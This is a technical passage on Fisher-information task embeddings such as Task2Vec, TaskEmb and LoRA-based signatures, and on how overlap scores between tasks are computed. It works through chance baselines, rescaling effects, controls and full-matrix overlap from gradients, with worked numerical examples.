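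So a Task2Vec embedding depends on what is predicted in a task as well as on the inputs. A filter can still get a high value on two clothing tasks because both classifiers use its output, and the embeddings don't show how each one uses it.

### The choice of probe network

To compare probes, Achille and colleagues used each probe's embeddings to choose a pretrained feature extractor for each of 50 species-classification tasks. They then measured the percentage by which the resulting error exceeded the error of the best extractor available.

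| Probe network | Excess error, all 50 tasks | Excess error, 10 tasks with the most data |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no probe | 59.52% | 13.95% |
| VGG-13 | 38.03% | 4.82% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.63% | 0.30% |
| ResNet | 9.97% | 0.00% |

The original table labels its last row "ResNet-13", probably by mistake, since the text describes a ResNet-34 and the number is identical to the paper's main ResNet-34 result.

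The VGG-13 probe did much worse than the two newer architectures. It also did worse than always choosing the plain ImageNet network, which gave an excess error of 30.18% on the same tasks. The candidate feature extractors were ResNet-34s, which may favour a ResNet probe, but the DenseNet probe did nearly as well.

A probe also needs features that suit the data. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) tried Task2Vec on Tox21, a benchmark of 12 tasks for predicting the toxicity of molecules. Across the 66 pairs of tasks, the correlation with the measured relationships between tasks was 0.03 for the diagonal Fisher and −0.08 for the full matrix. Comparing the tasks' gradients gave 0.65. The paper acknowledges that it did not adapt Task2Vec to molecules, so the result is stronger evidence against using the method without adapting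 it than against using it with a suitable probe.

### How much to average

Averaging within filters makes the vector shorter and less noisy, since the sampling errors of many weights partly cancel. But it also means that a Task2Vec embedding can support claims about shared filters, not shared weights. For example, suppose a filter has two weights, and task A has Fisher values of 1 and 0 for them while task B has 0 and 1. The tasks are sensitive to different weights, but both have a filter average of 0.5.

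Other implementations average over larger or smaller units. *Fishers for Free?* describes averaging over groups such as whole weight matrices, which leaves only a few hundred numbers for a model the size of BERT. Vu and colleagues averaged at several levels at once.

### From images to text, and from frozen to fine-tuned

Vu and colleagues called their language version TaskEmb. It departs from the Task2Vec recipe in several ways:

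- They fine-tune all of BERT on the task, instead of only a new classifier, and then discard the final task layer.
- They run the entire training set back through the model and compute the empirical Fisher.
- They compute it for the activations (the numbers passed between layers) as well as for the weights.
- They keep a separate embedding for each component of the network, such as the token embeddings, the attention layers and the feed-forward layers. These range from 768 numbers to millions.

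To find the source task most like a given target, TaskEmb ranks the candidates by cosine similarity separately for each component, then combines the rankings. A candidate gets 1/(60 + r) points for ranking r-th on a component, and its points are summed across components. A candidate ranked third on two components scores 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for one ranked first and tenth. TaskEmb therefore ranks tasks but doesn't give a single overlap score for a pair.

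Fine-tuning the network is the most contentious of these changes. Vu and colleagues concede that Fisher matrices are in theory more comparable when the feature extractor stays fixed. But they found that embeddings from fine-tuned models tracked transfer better when data was scarce, and left the reason to future work. The entries still correspond across models, since every model started from the same BERT and fine-tuning doesn't usually reorder its units. Fine-tuning may help because a frozen BERT with a new output layer is often poor at the task, so its Fisher values describe a network that hasn't really learned it.

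However, the empirical Fisher is least reliable on examples that the model has already fitted, and TaskEmb computes it on the same examples used for fine-tuning. Cosine similarity removes differences in overall scale but not the resulting distortion.

Task2Vec is also harder to apply to a modern language model, which predicts the next token with the same output layer whatever the task and so has no classifier to retrain. *Beyond Scale* (2023) applied Task2Vec to text by taking the Fisher of next-token predictions, which suits its purpose of measuring how varied a text dataset is. But if the model is frozen and the labels are sampled from its own predictions, the correct answers affect the embedding only as context for later tokens. Two tasks with identical prompts and different one-word answers would get identical embeddings. Separating them requires either some training on each task or the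 dataset's labels, which introduce bias.

For comparison, Vu and colleagues also built an embedding of the text alone by averaging BERT's final-layer representations without fine-tuning. This embedding grouped datasets by the source of their text. TaskEmb partly did the same, but it also placed two part-of-speech tagging tasks near each other even though their text came from different sources.

Task embeddings can also be learned directly, without the Fisher. In *Analysis and Prediction of NLP Models Via Task Embeddings*, Sileo and Moens (2021) trained one language model on 101 classification tasks at once, learning a 32-number vector for each task that adjusted the model's behaviour through a small shared module. Average accuracy was 79.7% with the learned vectors, 67.5% when a projection of Fisher embeddings replaced them, and 69.9% with embeddings of the text. The comparison somewhat favours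 the learned vectors, since they were trained for this purpose. The learned vectors were also unstable. For most types of task, a task's ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 10% to 20% from one training run to the next.

### Recent uses

Task2Vec is still used for images. In *Task2vec Readiness*, Mafuz and Silva (2026) applied it to federated learning, in which many devices or institutions (the clients) train a shared model without pooling their data. They embedded each client's data with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34, using at most 1,000 images per client and labels sampled from the model. Across eight combinations of dataset and number of clients, the average cosine similarity between clients' embeddings had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.99 with the shared model's final performance.

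Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because each covers only eight levels of imbalance between clients, and greater imbalance should lower both the similarity and the performance. A much simpler measure, how evenly each client's data is spread over the classes, had correlations between 0.73 and 0.98, though Task2Vec did better in seven of the eight cases.

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) uses the name "Task2Vec" for a different method, which trains a tiny network for 50 steps on each task and compresses its gradients or weights to about 16 numbers. Unlike the original method, this one uses neither Fisher values nor a fixed network, so its results shouldn't count for or against the original.

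### Embeddings from adapter weights

Many developers now fine-tune language models with LoRA, which keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction, the product BA of two thin matrices. The trained correction can serve as a signature of the task.

*Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks by how much the column spaces of their corrections overlap. A correction's column space is the set of directions in which it can push a layer's output. The overlap score runs from 0 to 1. Among six simple list and text tasks, it was relatively high for similar pairs, such as counting the letters in a list and counting the numbers in it.

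They turned to adapters partly because they consider Fisher embeddings infeasible for language models. That claim is true of the full matrix but seems too strong for the diagonal, which Vu and colleagues computed for every task in their study.

Researchers have not settled whether to compare adapters directly or to learn a comparison. *W2T* (2026) trained an encoder to read adapter weights and used it to find adapters suited to a given task. This method beat cosine similarity between the raw weights on three of four datasets, but did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

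Adapter similarity can also reflect the form of the input. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared adapters for models that take both images and text, and found the highest similarities among judging visual similarity, solving jigsaws and recognising art styles, which all involve several images at once. The paper suggests that these tasks need comparable skills, such as reasoning over pairs of images, but the shared format alone could explain the result. The clothing-attribute experiment avoided this problem by holding the images constant.

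Computing the Fisher diagonal of the adapter's own weights combines the two approaches but runs into the scale problem again. Doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA, and therefore the model, unchanged, but divides the Fisher values of B by four and multiplies those of A by four. More generally, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the model unchanged but can change the embedding. Taking the Fisher with respect to the full matrix W, at its corrected value W + BA, avoids this because the result depends on A and B only through their product.

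## Scoring the overlap of two tasks, and what chance alone gives

Researchers use at least four scores to compare two Fisher diagonals, and the same pair of tasks can get 0.76 on one and 0 on another. Two unrelated tasks can also score 0.95, depending on how the Fisher values are spread over the weights.

### Fisher overlap

Kirkpatrick and colleagues defined Fisher overlap for full matrices. They divide each task's matrix by its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries, written tr), which removes differences in overall size. They then compute the Fréchet distance d, a measure that statisticians use to compare Gaussian distributions:

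d² = ½ tr(F̂₁ + F̂₂ − 2(F̂₁F̂₂)^½)

overlap = 1 − d²

For diagonals, the matrix square root is the square root of each entry. Write fᵢ and gᵢ for the two tasks' values at weight i, each list scaled to sum to 1. Then

d² = ½(Σ fᵢ + Σ gᵢ − 2 Σ √(fᵢgᵢ)) = 1 − Σ √(fᵢgᵢ)

so

Fisher overlap = Σ √(fᵢgᵢ)

The sum is 0 when no weight has a positive value on both tasks, and 1 only when the two scaled lists are identical. A weight contributes a lot only if its value is a sizeable share of the total for each task.

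The original paper also gives d² as ½‖F̂₁^½ − F̂₂^½‖, where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, but this norm should be squared. Without the square, two tasks that share no weights would get an overlap of 1 − √2/2 = 0.29 instead of 0, which contradicts the paper's statement that zero means non-overlapping weights. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) repeats the formula without the square. Code that never returns an overlap below 0.29 probably uses this incorrect version.

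Even with the square restored, the second form equals the first only when the two matrices commute (F̂₁F̂₂ = F̂₂F̂₁). Diagonal matrices always commute, but full Fisher matrices generally don't, and the second form then gives a lower overlap than the first.

### Task2Vec distance, cosine and top-k overlap

Achille and colleagues compare two embeddings F_a and F_b by first dividing each entry by the sum of the two tasks' values for it:

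Task2Vec similarity = cos( F_a/(F_a + F_b), F_b/(F_a + F_b) )

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The symmetric Task2Vec distance is 1 minus this similarity.

Transfer between tasks often works better in one direction than in the other, so they also define an asymmetric version:

d(a → b) = d(a, b) − α · d(a, t₀)

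The formula uses task a's distance from the trivial embedding, t₀, as a proxy for its complexity, so it favours complex source tasks. With an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 as the probe, α = 0.15 worked best. The result can be negative, and Achille and colleagues concede that "distance" is an improper name for it.

The distance in *Fisher Task Distance and Its Application in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) is asymmetric for a different reason. It compares the Fisher matrices of two networks, one trained for task a and the other for task b, both computed on task b's data. The entries of the two matrices correspond only if the networks share an architecture and a starting point.

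Plain cosine compares F_a with F_b directly, without the division. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) call this cosine "Fisher overlap" in *Where Identity Lives*, so that name now refers to two scores that can differ by a factor of two. Sweeney's "Fisher alignment" is the cosine between full matrices.

Top-k overlap ignores the size of the values. It takes the fraction k of weights with the highest values on each task, then divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. This ratio is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union.

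### One pair of tasks, four answers

If a network has three weights and two tasks have Fisher diagonals F_a = (8, 1, 1) and F_b = (2, 1, 7), task a is mostly sensitive to the first weight and task b to the third.

- **Fisher overlap.** The scaled lists are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The square roots of the products are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.26, which add up to 0.76.
- **Task2Vec similarity.** The divided lists are (0.80, 0.50, 0.125) and (0.20, 0.50, 0.875). Their cosine is 0.53.
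- **Plain cosine.** The products add up to 24 and the lengths multiply to 59.7, which gives 0.40.
- **Top-1 overlap.** The highest-valued weights are different, so the score is 0.

Fisher overlap is high because taking the square root increases small shares. The third weight holds only 10% of task a's total but still adds 0.26 to the score. Cosine similarity multiplies the raw values, so the largest entries dominate the result.

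Both tasks barely depend on the second weight, yet it supplies almost half of the sum of products (0.25 out of 0.52), because Task2Vec's division turns equal values into 0.5 and 0.5 however small they are. If thousands of filters have values close to zero on both tasks, the noise in those values can affect the score more than the filters the tasks depend on. The variational estimator pulls such entries towards the same prior value on every task, which makes them look alike instead of random.

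The asymmetric version barely changes the result here. If t₀ is (1, 1, 1), the distance is 0.429 from a to b and 0.436 from b to a, compared with 0.469 for the symmetric version.

The element-wise division also doesn't remove an overall difference in scale between the tasks. Multiplying every entry of F_b by ten doesn't change Fisher overlap, cosine or top-1 overlap, but it raises the Task2Vec similarity from 0.53 to 0.66. Such a difference could easily arise from squaring whole-batch gradients for one task but not the other, or from using different amounts of data with the variational estimator. Scaling both diagonals to the same total before comparing them avoids the problem.

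### Chance levels

Suppose each task assigns its Fisher values to weights at random, drawing them independently from the same distribution. For a network with many weights, the sum of √(fᵢgᵢ) then settles at

chance level of Fisher overlap = E[√f]² / E[f]

If the two lists are independent, the average of √f·√g is the average of √f times the average of √g, which gives the numerator. The denominator comes from scaling each list to sum to 1. The chance level depends only on how unequal the Fisher values are, and it is 1 if every weight has the same value.

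Three distributions show the range.

If each value is the square of a single Gaussian gradient, E[√f] is the average absolute value of a Gaussian, which is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The chance level is therefore 2/π, or about 0.64.

Averaging ten squared gradients per weight makes the values more equal, which raises the chance level to 0.95. For an average of m squared gradients, the chance level is roughly 1 − 1/(2m).

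Suppose the Fisher values are log-normal, so their logarithm is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then E[√f]² is exp(μ + s²/4) and E[f] is exp(μ + s²/2), so the chance level is exp(−s²/4). This is 0.78 for s = 1, 0.37 for s = 2 and 0.11 for s = 3. At s = 2, the top 1% of weights have values more than 100 times the median.

Real networks look more like the log-normal case than the Gaussian one. According to *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024), only 0.001% of BERT's weights, 0.02% of GPT-2's and 0.0009% of T5's had a Fisher score of 0.01 or more. One threshold is not enough to determine s, but having so few high scores suggests that the chance level is low when overlap is measured on individual weights.

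The chance level for cosine similarity is E[f]²/E[f²], which is exp(−s²) for log-normal values. Two random sets that each hold a fraction k of the weights share a fraction k² of all weights and together cover 2k − k², so the chance level for the Jaccard index is k/(2 − k).

| How the Fisher values are distributed | Fisher overlap | Task2Vec similarity | Cosine | Jaccard, top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
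| One squared Gaussian | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Average of ten squared Gaussians | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Log-normal, s = 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Log-normal, s = 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

An overlap of 0.7 is therefore impressive in the last row but below chance in the second. So without a baseline, it is hard to interpret the 0.69 that *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) reports for two models' unshared knowledge.

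Task2Vec averages Fisher values within each filter, which makes them more equal, so a score computed on filters will usually have a higher baseline than one computed on weights. The unit of counting also matters for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, with one attribution method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 language models had a Jaccard index of 0.62 to 1.00 when the unit was a whole network component. When the unit was a single neuron, the index was at most 0.19 in every model, except for two closely related question-answering tasks.

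### Reading a Jaccard index

The chance level of the Jaccard index depends only on k, not on the distribution of Fisher values, and k varies widely between studies. Chance is 0.0005 for top-0.1% sets and 0.05 for top-10% sets. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found a Jaccard index below 0.1 between the weights with the highest Fisher values before fine-tuning and the weights that carried the fine-tuned skill. That could be up to about twice chance if each set held 10% of the weights, or up to about 2,000 times chance if each held 0.01%.

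The index has a lower maximum when the two sets differ in size. If one task's set holds 3% of the weights and the other's holds 1%, the index cannot exceed one third, even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, where they compared the weights that language models use for mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi. They scored weights by size times input activation, not by Fisher value, and kept those that ranked high for mathematics but not for general language tasks. English had the largest set. German and Hindi overlapped more than English and Hindi in many layers, which might mean that non-English languages share weights of their own, but Shomali and colleagues point out that the larger English set could also explain it. Dividing the intersection by the size of the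 smaller set would help to separate the two explanations.

The rule for choosing the sets can also push the index below chance. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, picked the 2% of neurons most selective for each of English, code, Spanish and Chinese in three language models. The highest Jaccard index between any two sets was 0.0029, well below the chance level of 0.01. But they ranked neurons by share, which is a neuron's activation in one domain divided by its total over all four. A neuron with a large share for Chinese must have small shares for the others, so part of the separation comes from the ranking. Their stronger evidence of separation is that switching off one language's neurons hurt performance in that language far more than in the others.

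### Weights that are sensitive on every task

The chance levels above assume that a weight's value on one task carries no information about its value on another. This assumption is almost certainly false in a pretrained network, because some weights affect the output whatever the input.

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, instead tested the weights with the lowest Fisher values. They used three sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and three sizes of the language model T5. For each task, they estimated the Fisher diagonal with labels sampled from the model, set the 10% of weights with the lowest values to zero, and measured accuracy on all the tasks. The pruned models kept their accuracy on every task, not just the one used to rank the weights. So which weights are insensitive seems to depend mostly on the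 network rather than the task.

*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) partly explains this for language models. A weight's Fisher value measures how differently the scores of the likely next tokens respond to a change in that weight. If the change raises all of those scores equally, the probabilities stay the same and the Fisher value is low. The paper does not fully explain how architecture and pretraining determine which weights have low Fisher values.

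The log-normal case shows how much a shared pattern can raise the score. Let ρ be the correlation between the two tasks' log Fisher values. The expected overlap becomes

exp(−s²(1 − ρ)/4)

With s = 2, the overlap is 0.37 when ρ = 0, as before, and 0.82 when ρ = 0.8. If every pair of tasks in the network has a correlation of 0.8, an overlap of 0.82 between two particular tasks does not show that they are more closely related than any other pair.

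### Rescaling a unit changes the score

Rescaling a ReLU unit, which alters a network's Fisher values but not its output, also changes the overlap score of two tasks.

If a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, multiplying the incoming weight by 3 and dividing the outgoing weight by 3 divides the incoming weight's Fisher value by 9 on every task and multiplies the outgoing weight's by 9. A Fisher diagonal of (0.9, 0.1) for task a then becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a diagonal of (0.1, 0.9) for task b becomes (0.011, 8.1).

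| Score | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher overlap | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Plain cosine | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Task2Vec similarity | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The network computes the same function for both tasks in both columns. Only the Task2Vec similarity is unchanged, because the factor of 9 cancels between the numerator and denominator of each entry. This is a good reason to prefer it when comparing scores across networks or layers, despite its trouble with small values.

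Another remedy is to multiply each Fisher value by the square of its weight before scoring. The rescaling raises the squared weight by the same factor that it lowers the Fisher value, so their product stays the same. This product measures sensitivity to a percentage change in the weight instead of an absolute one.

Training picks one of these equivalent settings more or less by accident. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that many configurations of the weights give the same performance, and argue from this that a good solution for a new task probably exists near the solution for the old one. Because the setting is accidental, an overlap score of 0.60 has no meaning by itself. Comparing pairs of tasks within one fixed network is safer, since every pair gets the same accidental scales, although a different scaling could still reorder the pairs.

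### Controls

A useful report of an overlap gives the scores that the same method produces when the answer is known.

Shuffling one task's Fisher values among the weights of each layer and recomputing the score gives the right chance level for the network, in place of the idealised ones, because it keeps the real distribution of values and each layer's total. For Fisher overlap, this chance level can be computed without random draws. The expected contribution of a layer with n weights after shuffling is exactly (Σ√fᵢ)(Σ√gᵢ)/n, with both sums over that layer.

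In the three-weight example, this gives 1.527 × 1.600 / 3 = 0.81. The observed overlap of 0.76 looks high, but it is below what the same values would give at random. The other scores are also below their averages over all shuffles: 0.53 against 0.63 for Task2Vec similarity, 0.40 against 0.56 for cosine, and 0 against 0.33 for top-1 overlap.

In a large network, even a trivial excess over the shuffled score is statistically significant. With a million independent weights, for example, the overlap would typically vary by less than 0.001 from one shuffle to another. The size of the excess therefore matters more than its p-value.

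Shuffling destroys the pattern of weights that are sensitive on every task, so the shuffled score is usually too low a baseline. Each task's overlap with a third, unrelated task is a better baseline because it keeps that pattern, but the result then depends largely on which third task is chosen. Armstrong and colleagues also looked for neurons specialised in academic subjects such as biomedicine or the humanities. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its total activation on one of four subjects, while about 1% passed that threshold for a language or for code. If the same holds for Fisher values, two English question-answering tasks will look closely related when the control is in Chinese, and perhaps unrelated when the control is a third subject in English. The best control has the same language, length and answer format as the tasks being compared.

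When there are many tasks, shuffling their labels can provide a chance baseline. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) computed the Jaccard index between the top 0.1% of neurons for every pair of tasks, then compared the average within a cognitive domain with the average across domains. Shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times showed how large a difference would arise by chance. The shuffle preserves the shared pattern because it changes only how the tasks are grouped, not the neurons' values. This test shows whether groups of tasks differ, but not whether any one pair has a high overlap.

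The split-half score, which compares estimates from two halves of the same task's examples, serves both as a check on the number of examples and as the ceiling. The chance calculation applies to it too. If the two estimates have the same true values and each averages m squared Gaussian gradients, the task's expected overlap with itself is again 0.64 for m = 1 and 0.95 for m = 10, however unequal the true values are.

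Each half-estimate uses only half the data, so this ceiling is a little too low for diagonals estimated from all of it. When the noise is small, the shortfall from 1 is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a score of 0.90 between halves suggests a ceiling of about 0.95 for the full estimates.

Random halves of a task's data share wording and format, though the same task can be worded and formatted in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits separately for different variants of the same task and compared the top 5% of their connections. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. These scores measure circuit overlap rather than Fisher overlap, but they suggest that a ceiling from reworded versions of a task could be well below one from random halves. An overlap of 0.5 between two different tasks might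 then be as high as the overlap between two phrasings of one of them.

With a floor and a ceiling, the score becomes easier to read as

(observed − unrelated) / (ceiling − unrelated)

If an unrelated task gives an overlap of 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.90, an overlap of 0.80 scores 0.5 because it is halfway between them. The score is unstable when the ceiling is close to the unrelated task's overlap, and the data then can't separate related tasks from unrelated ones.

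**Scores per layer.** One number for the whole network mostly reflects the layers with the largest Fisher values, and *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* found that weights with high scores concentrate in certain layers. The overall score splits exactly:

Fisher overlap = Σ over layers of √(a_L · b_L) · O_L

Here a_L and b_L are the shares of each task's total that layer L holds, and O_L is the overlap within the layer after rescaling its values to sum to 1. If one layer holds 90% of the total on both tasks and has an overlap of 0.9, and another holds 10% and has an overlap of 0.2, the network's score is 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. If the second layer's overlap fell to 0, the score would drop only to 0.81.

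Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured overlap layer by layer in a network with six hidden layers, trained on two versions of MNIST that differed in how the pixels were shuffled. As a control, they shuffled only an 8×8 square in the middle of the 28×28 image, so the two tasks were nearly identical, and the overlap stayed high throughout the network. When they shuffled a 26×26 square instead, the overlap was low in the early layers and high near the output. They concluded that the network used separate weights to process the two kinds of input but reused its later layers because the digit labels were the same.

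The similar pair shows that the score can be high, but there was no shuffled baseline to show how low it could go. Part of the drop in first-layer overlap would occur whether or not training had divided up the weights, because the Fisher value of a first-layer weight scales with the square of its input. Shuffling the pixels changes which weights receive ink and which receive blank background.

Each layer or group of weights needs its own baseline, because the distribution of Fisher values differs between them. Ko and colleagues wanted to delete facts about particular people from a vision-language model without harming its vision. They asked one set of questions about the life of a person in a photograph and another about visible details such as hair colour, then computed the cosine between the two Fisher diagonals in each part of the model. The overlap was highest in the vision encoder and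 the projector that connects it to the language model, lower in the language model's attention layers, and lowest in its feed-forward layers, which they chose to edit. But the chance level of the cosine for log-normal values is exp(−s²), where s is the standard deviation of their logarithms, so raising s from 1 to 1.5 lowers it from 0.37 to 0.11 with no change in how related the tasks are. Two other experiments, which restored activations and transplanted weights, also supported editing the feed-forward layers, so the choice doesn't depend on the cosine.

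The same caution applies to Wi and Park, who split the weight matrices of the language model RoBERTa into components ordered by size. They found that the Fisher overlap between its pretraining text and several language-understanding tasks fell steadily from the largest components to the smallest. They take this to mean that fine-tuning can reuse the large components and must adapt the small ones. If the Fisher values are more unequal in the groups of small components, the overlap would fall in the same way for unrelated tasks. Shuffling the values within each group would show how much of the decline comes from this inequality alone.

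## Weight directions that the diagonal misses

Two tasks can have identical Fisher diagonals and still depend on different combinations of the same weights. For example, one task may respond when two weights rise together, and the other when one rises and the other falls. The off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix distinguish these cases, and they can be used without storing the full matrix.

### Two tasks in four weights

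Take a layer whose weights form the 2×2 identity matrix W, and two vectors of length one:

v1 = (1, 1)/√2 and v2 = (1, −1)/√2

The identity matrix is the sum of two pieces:

W = v1v1ᵀ + v2v2ᵀ

On task A the input is always v1, and the network reads the layer's output along v1, which gives a score of v1ᵀWv1 = 1. A logistic function turns this score into the probability of "yes". Task B works the same way with v2. Subtracting v1v1ᵀ from W lowers task A's score to 0 and leaves task B's score at 1. Subtracting v2v2ᵀ does the reverse, so each task depends on its own component of W.

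The derivatives of the two scores with respect to the four weights are:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Task B | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Squared, either task | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

A weight's Fisher value is its squared derivative times p(1 − p), and p is 0.73 on both tasks. The two tasks have identical Fisher diagonals, so the diagonal overlap is 1.

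The full matrices give the opposite answer, an overlap of 0. Each task's Fisher matrix is p(1 − p) times ggᵀ, where g is the task's row of derivatives in the table (g_A or g_B). The product of the two matrices contains the factor g_A·g_B = ¼(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0. The diagonals miss this because the tasks differ only in the signs of their derivatives, and the diagonal entries use squared derivatives, which have no sign.

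The diagonal is accurate for individual weights. Setting the top-left weight to zero lowers both scores from 1 to ½, so both tasks depend on that weight. The tasks are separate only in that some changes to all four weights at once affect one task and not the other.

Rotating the coordinates makes the diagonal agree with the full matrix. If we measure the layer's inputs and outputs along v1 and v2, W is still the identity, but task A's derivatives become (1, 0, 0, 0) and task B's become (0, 0, 0, 1). The diagonal overlap falls to 0, although the network still computes the same function.

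*Rotate your Networks* (Liu, Masana and colleagues, 2018) uses such rotations to improve EWC. The method rotates each layer's inputs and outputs until the layer's Fisher matrix is roughly diagonal, then applies the usual penalty to the rotated weights. This works for one task at a time, but comparing two tasks is harder because a rotation that makes task A's matrix diagonal generally won't do the same for task B's.

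### Computing the full overlap from gradients

The full overlap doesn't require the full matrix. Sample N gradients for a task, divide each by √N, and make them the columns of a table G with one row per weight. Then F = GGᵀ. The overlap formula needs the square roots of the eigenvalues of F_A F_B, which is G_A G_Aᵀ G_B G_Bᵀ. Moving G_A from the front of this product to the back leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged and gives MMᵀ, where M = G_AᵀG_B. The square roots of the eigenvalues of MMᵀ are the singular values of M (the factors by which M stretches space along its principal directions). So

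Fisher overlap = (sum of the singular values of G_AᵀG_B) / √(tr F_A · tr F_B)

Each entry of M is the dot product of one gradient from task A and one from task B. The trace of F is the sum of the squared entries of G.

Suppose task C takes half its inputs from task A and half from task B, and reads out each input as its original task does. Its table has the columns g_A/√2 and g_B/√2, up to a scale factor that cancels. Comparing C with A gives M = (0.71, 0), so their overlap is 0.71. C's overlap with B is also 0.71, although A and B do not overlap.

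The formula also shows that the diagonal overlap can overestimate the full overlap but never underestimate it. The sum of the singular values of G_AᵀG_B is the largest value that Σᵢ aᵢ·bᵢ can reach when the columns of G_A are rotated freely, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the rows for weight i in the two tables. Each term is at most the product of the two row lengths, √(F_A,ᵢᵢ · F_B,ᵢᵢ), and these products add up to the diagonal overlap. So if the diagonal overlap is 0.2, the full overlap is at most 0.2, but a diagonal overlap of 0.9 leaves the full overlap almost undetermined.

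Memory is the main constraint. For a model with a million weights, 500 gradients take 2 gigabytes per task, compared with 4 terabytes for the full matrix. Computing M takes 250,000 dot products, or 250 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU does in about a second. For BERT-Base, the gradients would take 220 gigabytes per task, but M is a sum over layers, so a program can process one layer at a time and discard its gradients.

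Gradients for weight matrices can be stored in even fewer numbers. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) gives the standard derivation that the gradient for a weight is the activation entering it times the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit it feeds. For one input, a layer's whole gradient is therefore the outer product of the activation vector a and the derivative vector δ, and the dot product of two such gradients is (a·a′)(δ·δ′). A 4,096×4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but a and δ together have 8,192 entries. The reduction is smaller for language models, which apply the same matrix at every token position and so need a separate a and δ for each token. A 500-token passage needs 4.1 million numbers, about a quarter of the gradient's size.

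### The effect of few examples

N gradients can reveal at most N directions, so the full overlap needs far more data than the diagonal. Suppose a task's gradients spread evenly over D directions, with D much larger than N. Random-matrix theory then predicts that two independent samples of N gradients from this same task will have a full overlap of only about

0.85 · √(N/D)

With 10,000 directions and 100 gradients per sample, the full overlap is 0.085, although the true overlap is 1. If the gradients are Gaussian, the diagonals of the same two samples would overlap by about 0.995. Using four times as many gradients only doubles the full overlap.

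Sampling labels from a confident network further reduces the effective number of gradients, because the rare labels supply almost all of the trace. In the earlier example with p = 0.98, only about ten of 500 gradients would contribute much to the trace.

The split-half check is essential here because a full overlap of 0.08 between two tasks could mean that they are unrelated, or that they are identical but the samples are too small.

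### Low-rank Fisher matrices

Fewer examples are enough if the gradients concentrate in a few directions. A low-rank approximation of the Fisher matrix keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. We can compute them from the small N×N matrix GᵀG, where the columns of G are the gradients of the N examples.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, show how much the concentration depends on the data. They studied a training method that stores gradients from old tasks and removes the part of each new update that lies along them. On rotated MNIST digits, storing the top 100 principal directions worked about as well as storing 200 randomly chosen gradients and needed half the memory. The top 200 directions captured 90.71% of the variance. The advantage was smaller on MNIST with shuffled pixels. They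 attribute this to a lack of structure in the data, which forces the method to keep more directions.

Wang, Gupta and Dong (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found an extreme case in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. When the input is mostly noise, the gradients for different examples point in nearly the same direction, so the empirical Fisher is close to ggᵀ for a single vector g. Storing g takes the same memory as storing the diagonal, which contains the squares of g's entries, but it also keeps their signs. Combined with replay, which retrains the model on generated samples of old tasks, rank-1 EWC led to less forgetting than diagonal EWC on four image datasets.

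This result probably doesn't extend to the true Fisher. These models usually have a squared-error loss, in which case an output sampled from the model is the prediction plus independent noise in every pixel. Each image then contributes many gradient directions instead of one.

### Subspace and kernel overlap

A simpler comparison ignores the eigenvalues. Take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each task, put them in the columns of V_A and V_B, and compute

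subspace overlap = (sum of the squared entries of V_AᵀV_B) / k

The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are orthogonal, and it averages about k/n for random directions among n weights. The score can depend strongly on the choice of k. If task A has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1 along two directions and task B has 0.1 and 0.9 along the same two, the subspace overlap is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. The Fisher overlap for the same tasks is 0.60.

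*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) shows, for a different Fisher matrix, that the chance level is also easy to underestimate. That matrix measures how a language model's next-token probabilities respond to changes in its activations, not its weights, and the paper compares models, not tasks. Each eigenvector corresponds to a pattern of probability changes over the vocabulary. For models from different families, the top six patterns had a subspace overlap of 0.698.

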